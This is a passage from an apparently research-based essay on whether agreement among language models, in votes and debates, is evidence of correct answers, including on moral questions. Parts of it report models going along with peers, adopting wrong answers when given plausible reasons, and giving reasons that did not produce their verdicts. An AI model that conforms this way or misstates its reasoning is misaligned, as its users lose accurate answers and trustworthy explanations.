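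A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single judge even when the judges' average accuracy is above half. Suppose each judge is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the rest, which makes 60 per cent overall. A majority of five judges is then right on 99 per cent of the first half and 16 per cent of the second, or 58 per cent overall. Adding more judges lowers the total towards 50 per cent. The judges never influence one another, and their errors are correlated only because they find the same questions misleading.

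### How often models make the same mistakes

Statisticians convert correlated errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/ρ, however many join.

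In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. A majority of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

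When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if they were independent. Unanimity was therefore evidence of the right answer, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be. Kohli's corresponding effective number for people was 5.8. That comparison is probably biased in people's favour, because the answer key was the human majority's answer, so any error that most people share would count as correct.

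Newer, more accurate models do not make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

If two judges are each right 92 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 0.6 per cent of questions, and the odds that they are right when they agree will be about 132 to 1. If they are both wrong at 7.7 times that rate, or on about 5 per cent of questions, the odds fall to about 18 to 1. One judge alone gives odds of 11.5 to 1, so the second opinion then adds only a little.

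On a separate set of comparisons about safety, the three models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time. Combining leading models with older open-weight ones gave more independent evidence, because the two groups shared few errors. This didn't always make the vote more accurate, and on the first set of comparisons the three leading models did slightly better without the weaker judges.

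Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5 per cent.

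Some errors that models appear to share may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions that all 37 models got wrong, and attributed some of the models' agreement on a supposedly wrong answer to flaws in the test. If the models and the answer key share an error, researchers will count it as a correct answer, so it can't show up in these figures.

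Agreement between different models can still be more informative than agreement between copies of one model. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer on which different models agreed usually beat choosing one model's most common answer. One test used a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. *LLMs as a Jury* concludes that even leading models err differently enough for their agreement to carry information. This is compatible with the high correlations, since consulting a second model that shares half of the first one's errors is still better than asking the first model twice.

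### How sensible people can agree on very little evidence

All of these figures describe models that answered separately. Interaction adds another source of dependence, and can do so even if every participant reasons well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private clue and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues.

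Suppose each person has a clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and follows it when their evidence is evenly balanced. The first two people choose A. The third has a clue that favours B but can infer two clues for A, so the reasonable choice is A. The third person would have chosen A with either clue, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third. The same applies to everyone after them, so a hundred people can agree on A because of only two clues.

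An information cascade of this kind is right about 69 per cent of the time. If 101 people had each voted based on their own clue, the majority would have been right 98 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that a small amount of new public information can reverse a cascade, because so little evidence supports it.

Round-robin debates have the same structure, since later speakers see earlier verdicts before they commit. The first round of a synchronous debate avoids this problem. A cascade also depends on people seeing choices without the clues behind them, whereas debaters explain their verdicts. These explanations could prevent a cascade if they reported what had led to each verdict and later speakers weighed that information properly. The first condition is doubtful, given the evidence that models rationalise their verdicts.

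### Averaging and influence

Researchers in opinion dynamics use methods from physics to study how views spread. They mostly examine how groups come to agree, not whether the groups are right. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to an objectively true statement. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied when agreement is also accurate. They used a classic model in which each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's.

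If everyone is connected, directly or through others, such a group normally agrees on a weighted average of its members' starting estimates, where each person's weight measures their influence on the outcome. Golub and Jackson assumed that the starting estimates equal the truth plus independent errors that average zero. They proved that a growing group's consensus then approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

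A consensus among five people makes full use of their five estimates if they all have equal influence. If one person has 60 per cent of the influence and the others have 10 per cent each, the consensus is only as accurate as an equal average of 2.5 estimates, because 1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5. In GPT-4.1's synchronous debates with Gemini, GPT's influence was close to total. Almost every late agreement was on GPT's first verdict, so those agreements were about as reliable as GPT alone. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all the starting estimates are ten points too high, the consensus will be too.

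Language models don't always average their own confidence with a peer's. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gave eight small open-weight models a claim, a record of their earlier confidence in it and a peer's confidence, then measured their new confidence. Any average must lie between the two starting figures, but 22 to 68 per cent of the new figures, depending on the model, did not.

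Dhayalkar also measured how an exchange changed two models' average confidence, a direct example of the likelihood test. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, confidence rose by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, both for true claims and for popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, so high confidence after such an exchange is not evidence that a claim is true. With Llama 3.1 8B, confidence rose by 0.19 for true claims and fell by 0.09 for myths. In groups of 12 agents, Llama ended with an average confidence of 0.14 in two myths, while Gemma 3 4B ended at 0.79.

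A process tracks the truth if it tends to reach the correct answer and would have reached a different answer if that one had been correct. By this standard, Llama's exchanges tracked the truth on these claims, but Qwen's did not. But Llama had probably learned during training that the myths are false, so it may do worse on questions its training did not settle.

### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

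Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for their finding that debate seldom beats a vote on the first answers. They model each copy's belief as something like a bag of marbles, with one colour for each answer. A copy with six marbles for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. After each round, the copy adds one marble for every answer it has seen, including its own.

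If five copies start like this, an average of three will answer correctly. Each copy then has nine marbles for the right answer out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. In general, if a copy has A marbles, believes the right answer to degree p and sees N answers, then

expected new belief = (pA + pN) ÷ (A + N) = p

In an individual debate, the copies' belief in the right answer rises to 73 per cent if all five happen to be right and falls to 40 per cent if all are wrong, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

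Agreement can therefore grow while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a debate brings every group to a single answer but leaves its members' average accuracy at 60 per cent. The shared answer is then right 60 per cent of the time, whereas a vote on the five initial answers would have been right 68 per cent. The theorem doesn't imply complete agreement, since the marbles usually settle into a mixture, but models that conform more strongly could reach it.

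The result requires a copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it sees, including itself. This holds when identical copies all see one another's answers, but it can fail when they are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours. For a group of different models, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the group's pooled belief stays constant on average if all the models see one another and start with the same number of marbles.

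The theorem shows that debate won't raise expected accuracy if models treat answers purely as votes. Its most important assumption is that right and wrong answers carry equal weight, so no argument can be more convincing than another. The theorem therefore can't show that arguments are useless.

The experiments fit the theorem only roughly. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed nearly level on most tasks, but Qwen's fell from 49 to 40 per cent on formal logic, which the theorem doesn't predict. Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. Ordinary five-round debate between Qwen copies averaged 70.8 per cent across the seven tasks. Freezing a copy's answer as soon as it was correct raised this to 82.9 per cent, but that requires the answer key. Letting copies keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority gave 75.2 per cent,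 below the 76.9 per cent for a vote without debate.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the assumption about equal marbles by letting each copy add further marbles according to its own critique of the answers it has read. In the example above, if a copy's critique adds four marbles for the right answer and one for the wrong, its belief in the right answer rises from 60 to 65 per cent (13 out of 20). If the critique adds two for the right answer and three for the wrong, that belief falls to 55 per cent. Debate therefore helps if critique favours the right answer more strongly than the copy's existing belief does. The guaranteed gains shrink with each round and the copies' answers become more correlated, which may be why accuracy often peaks early.

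*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) similarly concludes that giving more weight to confident answers raises expected accuracy if models state how sure they are and are surer when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale theorem with a result in which a single strongly correct response raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round. These results are compatible with Choi's because they assume that models respond to something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

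A more sweeping objection comes from information theory. According to *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), Shin showed that a closed discussion can't add information about the truth, since each round draws only on the previous one. This rules out learning new facts about the world, but participants can still work out what the available facts imply, as someone does when proving a theorem alone. The study's remedy is to give participants different evidence so that they have information to share.

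### Shared misconceptions

In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu analyse what happens when models begin with the same mistaken idea. They assume that a model answers by inferring an underlying concept from the question and its peers' responses. The model takes the weight it would give each concept without peers and, for each peer response, multiplies it by how well the concept explains that response.

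For example, suppose a question alone makes the right concept three times as likely as a misconception, and each peer's response is twice as likely under the misconception. After one peer, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the right concept. After two they are 3 to 4, and after five they are 3 to 32. The rule counts each response as independent evidence, so enough repetition can outweigh the question. But five peers with the same training may be repeating one mistake, in which case they should count as one peer and the odds should stay at 3 to 2.

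Estornell and Liu prove from these assumptions that a debate's expected accuracy falls as more of its participants share a misconception. They also prove that adding identical copies makes a round of debate less and less likely to change the leading concept. They warn that adding different models may not help either, because models with similar training data are likely to share misconceptions.

In Estornell and Liu's experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, debate still beat a single answer in most tests. Six copies of GPT-3.5 improved from 53 to 88 per cent on arithmetic, though the main comparison doesn't include a vote on first answers. Estornell and Liu then kept only varied, relevant responses after each round and had a model list and correct the errors in them. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy after debate from 63 to 69 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.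 Selecting varied responses keeps minority views in the debate, but correcting errors works only if a model can recognise a misconception when it looks for one.

### Do dependent believers add evidence?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in people. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from the followers' agreement, however many there are. Goldman argues that a follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to accept the guru's opinion when it is true than when it is false. He calls a follower who does not meet this condition a "non-discriminating reflector". Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, likewise holds that how strongly many people's agreement counts as evidence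 depends on how independently they reached their opinions.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) replies in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* that people who rely on a source seldom do so blindly. They may check whether it is reliable, watch for signs of error and take responsibility for what they come to believe. Two people who accept a claim from the same source may therefore both add support for it, because either might have rejected it. Someone who repeats everything they hear is a poor example of a person who relies on a source, since we wouldn't ordinarily treat them as a competent judge.

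The example of the five judges shows how far the two positions are compatible. Suppose each of the other four would accept the first judge's answer 80 per cent of the time if it were right and 60 per cent of the time if it were wrong. Unanimity then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.5 × (0.8 ÷ 0.6)⁴, or about 4.7, even though all four depend on the first. If they would accept it 80 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong, the factor is 1.5, which comes from the first judge alone. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well real followers can tell right answers from wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that the four make their mistakes independently. If all of them would miss the same flaw in the argument, their combined approval is little more evidence than one person's.

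Researchers can use questions with an answer key to measure whether language models adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones. In Hao and colleagues' tests, a copy of GPT-4o with a wrong answer was only about 1.4 times as likely to adopt an available right answer as a copy with the right answer was to adopt a wrong one. Identical copies are also likely to miss the same flaws.

### Spreading a good argument

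A group of mathematicians may all accept a theorem because one of them showed the others a proof. Although the idea came entirely from that person, the group's agreement is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, because each of them could check the proof and would probably have rejected a bad one. Discussion can spread one person's discovery to the whole group, which a vote on separate opinions could not do.

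Suppose each of five judges has a 20 per cent chance of finding a decisive argument and otherwise guesses between two answers. Each alone is right 60 per cent of the time, as before, and a majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. Now suppose they talk first, and everyone recognises a decisive argument on hearing it. At least one judge finds such an argument 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and otherwise the group guesses. All five then agree every time, and they are right 84 per cent of the time.

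If the judges think so alike that either all of them find the argument or none does, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time and discussion does not help. Independence therefore matters more before the discussion than after it. The judges need to look for arguments in different places, but once one of them has found a good argument, the others can rely on it without harm.

The method works only if some participant has the reason, the others can recognise it, and good arguments spread better than bad ones. To see how much the last condition matters, suppose each judge also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a bad argument for the wrong answer, and that this argument persuades everyone unless someone also offers a good one. A single judge is now right 55 per cent of the time.

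| What decides the answer | Group is right |
|---|---|
| A vote without discussion | 59% |
| Discussion in which a good argument always beats a bad one | 76% |
| Discussion in which the group adopts one of the arguments found, at random | 64% |
| Discussion in which a bad argument always beats a good one | 51% |

In this example, even a group that can't tell good arguments from bad ones gains something from discussion, because its members find good arguments twice as often as bad ones. If bad arguments have the advantage, discussion is worse than both voting and asking one judge. The group agrees every time in all three kinds of discussion, so you can't tell from its agreement which kind took place.

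Language models often seem to meet the first condition. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in a test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, although with so many models some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Recognising the right answer is harder. In the planted-answer experiment, GPT-4o seldom switched to the right answer when a single peer gave it without reasons, and plausible reasons made models more likely to adopt wrong answers. Debate has done better on hard mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

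Liu and colleagues try to improve recognition by training. They show a model two of its own attempts at a mathematics problem, usually with different answers, and reward it when its next answer is correct. They report that this training made debates between copies of the model more accurate and improved the model's answers when it worked alone. The reward depends on checking each final answer, so the method needs problems with known solutions.

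## Can agreement track the truth on a moral question?

What we can learn from the three models' agreement about the Disneyland trip depends partly on what, if anything, makes a moral answer right. Philosophers have several rival accounts of this.

### Agreement as evidence of moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. If they are right, agreement on a moral question can be evidence, just as agreement on an exam question can, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

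Some realists also treat growing agreement as evidence for realism itself. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses arguments of this kind by Michael Smith, Peter Singer, David Brink and Michael Huemer. Over the past few centuries, opinion has turned against slavery and towards democracy and women's rights. Huemer argues that slavery was abolished because it was unjust and people came to see that it was, much as physicists come to agree on a theory because it fits the world.

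Bernard Williams allows that people might come to agree about ethics, but he denies that the way things actually are would explain their agreement, the way it can explain agreement in science. Hilary Putnam quotes the passage in the lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*.

Hassan leaves open whether moral facts exist and asks how people came to agree. A moral debate supports the realist's case only if at least one party hears a sound argument, recognises that it is sound, and changes their view for that reason. People also give way because a speaker is eloquent or attractive, because they are afraid to stand out, or because they lack the means to object. Hassan cites an experiment, published by Sherif in 1936, in which people in a dark room watched a light that seemed to move. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first but converged once they had to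 describe it to a group, although the light had never moved. Hassan attributes the convergence to the fear of standing out, but people who were unsure of what they saw could also have used one another's reports as information.

Models in a debate read one another's arguments, so some may well encounter a sound one. The experiments give much less reason to think that they recognise it and change their verdicts because of it. Longer arguments for wrong answers misled models more than shorter ones, and GPT-4.1's verdicts prevailed over Gemini's largely because GPT-4.1 seldom changed them. Agreement between models also cannot replace human agreement in the realists' historical argument, because the models learned from human writing, including what people wrote after they had turned against slavery.

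A realist also doesn't have to believe that every moral question has an answer. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, describes even a strong form of realism as the claim that some moral truths are objective, not that all of them are. Someone could think slavery is objectively wrong but that there is no fact about who is to blame for a quarrel over a holiday. If that view is right, agreement about the quarrel can't track the truth, however well the models argue.

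### Agreement that helps make a norm valid

Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) quotes Christine Korsgaard's contrast between this view and realism. Realists think a procedure for answering moral questions is correct because it leads to the facts, whereas Korsgaard thinks there are answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, just as a fair lottery has a winning ticket only because of the draw.

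John Rawls proposed such a procedure for principles of justice. In his "original position", imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what religion they will have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy*, Rawls conjectured that certain principles are sound because they can be represented as the outcome of this procedure. The agreement that matters is hypothetical, so five language models agreeing on a principle wouldn't make it just. Their agreement might still be evidence of what Rawls's imaginary people would choose. The models could be wrong about that, so the likelihood ratio applies again, with the imaginary choice in place of a moral fact.

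Jürgen Habermas thought that real people have to hold the discussion, because in a society with many ways of life nobody can work out alone how a norm looks from everyone else's position. Habermas (1998) states two principles in *Communicative Ethics*. Under the discourse principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse, a discussion in which they give one another reasons. Under the principle of universalisation (U), a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if the norm were generally followed.

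On this view, agreement plays different roles in factual and moral questions. Agreement on a factual claim only points to its truth. Agreement on a norm also helps to make the norm valid, provided that the discussion meets four conditions:

- nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded;
- everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute;
- participants mean what they say;
- there is no coercion, so that only the better reasons decide whether participants say yes or no.

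Debates between models come closest to meeting the second condition, because the software gives every model a turn. They clearly fail the first when they concern people who are absent, such as the girlfriend who wanted to go to Florida. The models had only what her boyfriend had written about her. In *Narration-of-Thought*, agents represented different stakeholders, which can bring neglected interests into a discussion. But when an agent accepts a norm on someone's behalf, that person still hasn't accepted it.

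Sincerity is a problem because the reasons a model gives are often not what produced its verdict. It is also doubtful that a model can mean what it says in Habermas's sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if such competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. On the last condition, models in many experiments responded to how many peers held an answer or to the label on it, neither of which is a reason about the case.

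Habermas also distinguishes agreement from a contract, which each party accepts for its own reasons. The agents in *Narration-of-Thought* that accepted a merged proposal because they could live with it reached something closer to a contract. His principles are for general norms. Whether a norm fits a particular case is a separate question, and most of the debates on Reddit disputes were about verdicts on particular cases.

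Human discussions often fall short of these conditions too. Habermas presents them as assumptions that people can't avoid making when they argue seriously, and he tries to derive (U) from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation succeeds, and that he gradually turned to a more modest defence. The four conditions may therefore describe a fair discussion without establishing that its results are binding. Someone who accepts the whole theory could still use models to collect objections that affected people might raise, as long as those people then hold the discussion themselves.

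### Shared attitudes, shared errors and local standards

Expressivists think moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe facts. On this view, when two people agree that a man acted badly, they share an attitude towards what he did. It is unsettled whether language models have attitudes. If they don't, their agreement at most reflects the attitudes of the people who wrote their training texts and rated their answers.

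Error theorists hold that moral statements are meant to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. If they are right, models that agree that someone acted wrongly all make the same mistake, and a better discussion would not have led them to a true verdict of that kind.

Moral relativists hold that a moral judgement is true only relative to some framework, such as a community's standards. Tersman (2026), in *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, points out that relativists can deny that two speakers who seem to disagree really do, because the same sentence may have different truth conditions for each of them. But there can still be a right answer about what a given standard requires. If the question is whether the man broke a particular community's norms, the answer the models agree on could be right or wrong, and a survey of that community could check it.

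Agreement between language models on a moral question doesn't show whose standard they have applied. Putnam's lecture includes Williams's example of the word "chaste". Members of a traditional community can know that someone is chaste, while outsiders who don't share the community's concerns would not use the word, even if they knew when its members would. Language models have learned from the writing of both groups, and their developers have then trained them further, so the models may be applying one community's standard or mixing several.

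### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers usually use a method, reflective equilibrium, that doesn't require them to settle these disputes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with judgements about what is right or wrong, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises both until they fit together. In the narrow version, the starting judgements hardly change. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, and may reject judgements that once seemed obvious.

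Suppose someone judges that the man in the Disneyland dispute did nothing wrong, and explains this by the principle that nobody has to spend their savings on what a partner wants. They then imagine that the partner needs the money to visit a dying parent. If refusing seems wrong in that case, they can limit the principle to wishes that aren't urgent, accept that refusing is permissible after all, or look for a different principle. Whichever they choose, they have to test the resulting principle on further cases.

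The Reddit debates gave models little opportunity to do this. Each debate covered one dispute and nothing carried over, so a model could clear someone of blame on a principle that it ignored in the next debate. Models can therefore agree on a thousand verdicts even if no set of principles fits them all.

The method also requires the starting judgements to be what Rawls called "considered", meaning that people make them when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. A language model has no savings or holiday at stake, so in one respect it is better placed than the couple. But Rawls also set aside judgements made with hesitation. Gemini often gave one verdict when asked alone and another at the start of a debate, which makes it hard to treat either as a firm conviction. Models that change their advice when the same two reasons come in a different order also lack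 moral robustness.

Human experts have similar weaknesses. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Rawls accepted that the path a person's reflection takes might influence where they end up, and that there might be more than one equilibrium.

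Norman Daniels added that a background theory supports a principle only if it rests partly on judgements other than the ones the principle was meant to explain. Otherwise, someone who cites the theory as support is counting the same judgements twice. Similarly, if debating models converge on a verdict and cite the same values only because of that verdict, the values don't give it any further support.

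### Biases that survive discussion

The main objection to relying on reflection is that it can make people's views consistent without making them right. Street (2006) turns this objection into an argument against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Natural selection strongly influenced human values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. Street argues that if this influence has no connection with independent moral truths, most of our values are probably wrong, since they would match those truths only by luck, like a boat reaching Bermuda when left to the wind and tides.

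A realist might reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against our other value judgements, together with the facts. If most of the judgements we start with are wrong, so are most of those we use to check them. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call a related complaint the "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out Objection".

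Realists can also say that evolution favoured creatures that could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that judging that we should care for our children helped our ancestors reproduce because it led them to care for their children, whether or not the judgement was true. Street's argument has less force against views on which moral truth depends on our own attitudes or on what we would agree to, since on those views there is no wholly independent truth for our judgements to have missed.

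Training has shaped language models' judgements much as evolution shaped ours. It rewards models for agreeing with what people write and prefer, so if human moral opinion is mostly right, models probably start with mostly right judgements. But they are also likely to have learned any moral mistake that people share, and discussion with a similarly trained model is unlikely to remove it.

Discussion can still expose some biases. Suppose models tend to side with whoever tells the story. They may clear a man after reading his account of a quarrel, then blame him after reading his girlfriend's account, and a peer could point out the contradiction. Models do change some verdicts when a story's point of view changes, so such contradictions exist. But if models give personal freedom too much weight compared with duties to a partner, whoever tells the story, their verdicts could be consistent, and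 a search for contradictions would miss the bias. Even when models find a contradiction, they correct the mistake only if they drop the wrong verdict and keep the right one.

*moral lottery* (2011), a reply to Street, holds that nobody could show that evolution gave us true moral beliefs without assuming that some moral beliefs are true, and that this doesn't count against those beliefs. On this view, we have to start from what seems most plausible on reflection. This is a reasonable answer when people are examining their own values, because they have no other starting point. It gives less support to the models' agreement, because people who assess the models can compare the models' judgements with their own instead of starting from them.

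Discussion can improve a judgement without proving it right. A participant might notice that the man had promised the trip, or that nobody had considered what the girlfriend would lose by giving it up. Realists can welcome such corrections because a verdict that overlooks relevant facts is more likely to be wrong. Habermas holds that a norm can be valid only if everyone's interests count. An expressivist can say that people have reason to reconsider an attitude that rests on a factual mistake. Even an error theorist can agree that the participants are better informed, though not that their moral verdict is any closer to the truth.

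Most views of ethics would count these as improvements, but debate doesn't guarantee them, because groups of models can also lose relevant facts as they talk.

People using wide reflective equilibrium can also consider theories about where their judgements come from. Peter Singer argued that people object more strongly to pushing someone to their death than to causing a death by diverting a trolley because pushing resembles the violence our ancestors knew. Someone who accepts this explanation can give the reaction less weight, even if everyone shares it. A group of models could likewise correct for a known tendency to side with narrators, but someone would first have to discover the tendency, which they couldn't do from the models' agreement.

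### Undisputed cases as an answer key

Hardly anyone disputes that torturing a person for fun is wrong. Researchers could collect cases like this, treat the accepted answers as correct, and count harmful and beneficial adoptions as they do with exam questions. If debate moved models towards the accepted answers, that might be a reason to trust debate on harder cases. One advantage of this approach is that people with very different views of ethics can accept the same answer key.

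Broad agreement has been badly wrong before, however. Huemer notes that mainstream views from earlier centuries on matters such as slavery and torture now seem shocking. Under an answer key based on those views, some critics of these practices would have been scored as wrong. Asking experts to write the key doesn't avoid the problem. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, so people would have to settle some of the disputed questions before they could agree on who was qualified to answer them.

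Models also seldom change their answers to clear cases when they debate, so researchers would probably have to plant wrong answers to see many changes. And a model may simply be repeating the accepted answer from its training. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting people's moral verdicts with predicting their answers to mathematical questions. A program that predicted the mathematical answers perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and would not thereby be good at mathematics.

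Their experiments suggest that skill on familiar cases may not carry over to harder ones. They gave six models 12 short moral scenarios from published research and asked them to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what else they would need to know. Lay people answered the same questions, and 590 other people compared pairs of answers without an answer key. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished scenarios, removing morally loaded language and surrounding the relevant features with irrelevant details.

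The table shows how often a judge would prefer a language model's choice of relevant features to a lay person's, according to the paper's statistical model. A dash means there was no statistically clear difference.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
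| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four models did better than lay people on the published scenarios and none did worse, but on the new ones three did worse and none did better. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. No model was clearly worse than lay people at explaining why its chosen features mattered or at reaching a conclusion, so the main weakness was identifying what was relevant. This matters for debate because models can't discuss a consideration none of them has identified.

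The experiments can't show how much of the models' earlier success came from memory. The new scenarios were unfamiliar, and their moral content was harder to identify, so either change could have lowered the scores. The researchers also had several lay answers for each scenario and used the best, so these answers were better than typical ones. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new scenarios, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o.

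Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on the new scenarios. They may have been no more skilled at these tasks, or the judges, who were not selected for expertise in ethics, may not have recognised their greater skill. The same doubt applies to the models' scores, which measure which answers people preferred.

The six models are now old, and a follow-up with newer ones was more favourable. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios. They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated conversations and asked again. The two sets of lists had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios. The number of features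 listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same.

This is good evidence that the newer models are not easily distracted. But the follow-up was easier in one respect, because the researchers kept only scenarios that scored high enough on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, whereas the earlier study had removed morally loaded language from its hard cases. The new method needs no answer key because it measures only whether a model's lists stay the same. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gave a generic list for every scenario would get a perfect score, and several such models would agree with one another every time.

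## Which tests could separate good reasons from mutual influence?

Even without an answer key for moral questions, researchers can change one feature of a debate at a time and see whether the verdict changes. If a model changed its verdict for a good reason, it should keep the new one after the other models are removed. The content of their arguments should also affect its verdict more than the number of models or who spoke first. Published experiments test several of these predictions, though mostly on questions other than moral dilemmas.

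### Private answers and second thoughts

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five GPT-3.5 agents discuss questions from international opinion polls, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent played someone of a different nationality and answered privately before and after the discussion. If an agent voices the group's view during the discussion but returns to its own afterwards, it has probably only gone along with the others.

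When one agent disagreed with the other four, it changed its private opinion after 46 per cent of debates, usually to the group's final answer. With two dissenters, the rate was similar, at 44 per cent. Agents in groups that had agreed from the start still changed their opinions 15 per cent of the time. Some agents that spoke first voiced a new opinion after reading only who was taking part, so no peer's argument can have caused the change.

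Baltaji and colleagues also report that about half of the time, lone dissenters who kept their private opinion had voiced a different one in the debate. They attribute this to peer pressure. However, their table gives a figure of 73 per cent, and 84 per cent for groups that had agreed from the start, where no one faced an opposing majority. Part of the effect must therefore have a cause other than peer pressure, perhaps errors in the automatic summaries of the discussion.

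If a model returns to its old opinion after the discussion, it was not lastingly persuaded. A lasting change is harder to interpret, because the model may be repeating its answer from the discussion, or it may have changed its answer without influence from its peers.

A self-reflection control tests whether copies of a model would come to agree just by reconsidering their answers alone. Batra and colleagues ran one for twelve rounds with groups of three copies. On questions where the copies first disagreed, 94 to 99 per cent of groups were unanimous by the end of the debate, compared with about 36 per cent when the copies reconsidered alone. Reconsidering therefore explains only a minority of the agreement. The control can't show whether the peers contributed arguments or just a majority. In shorter debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the group settled on the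 initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases.

### Votes, arguments and speaking order

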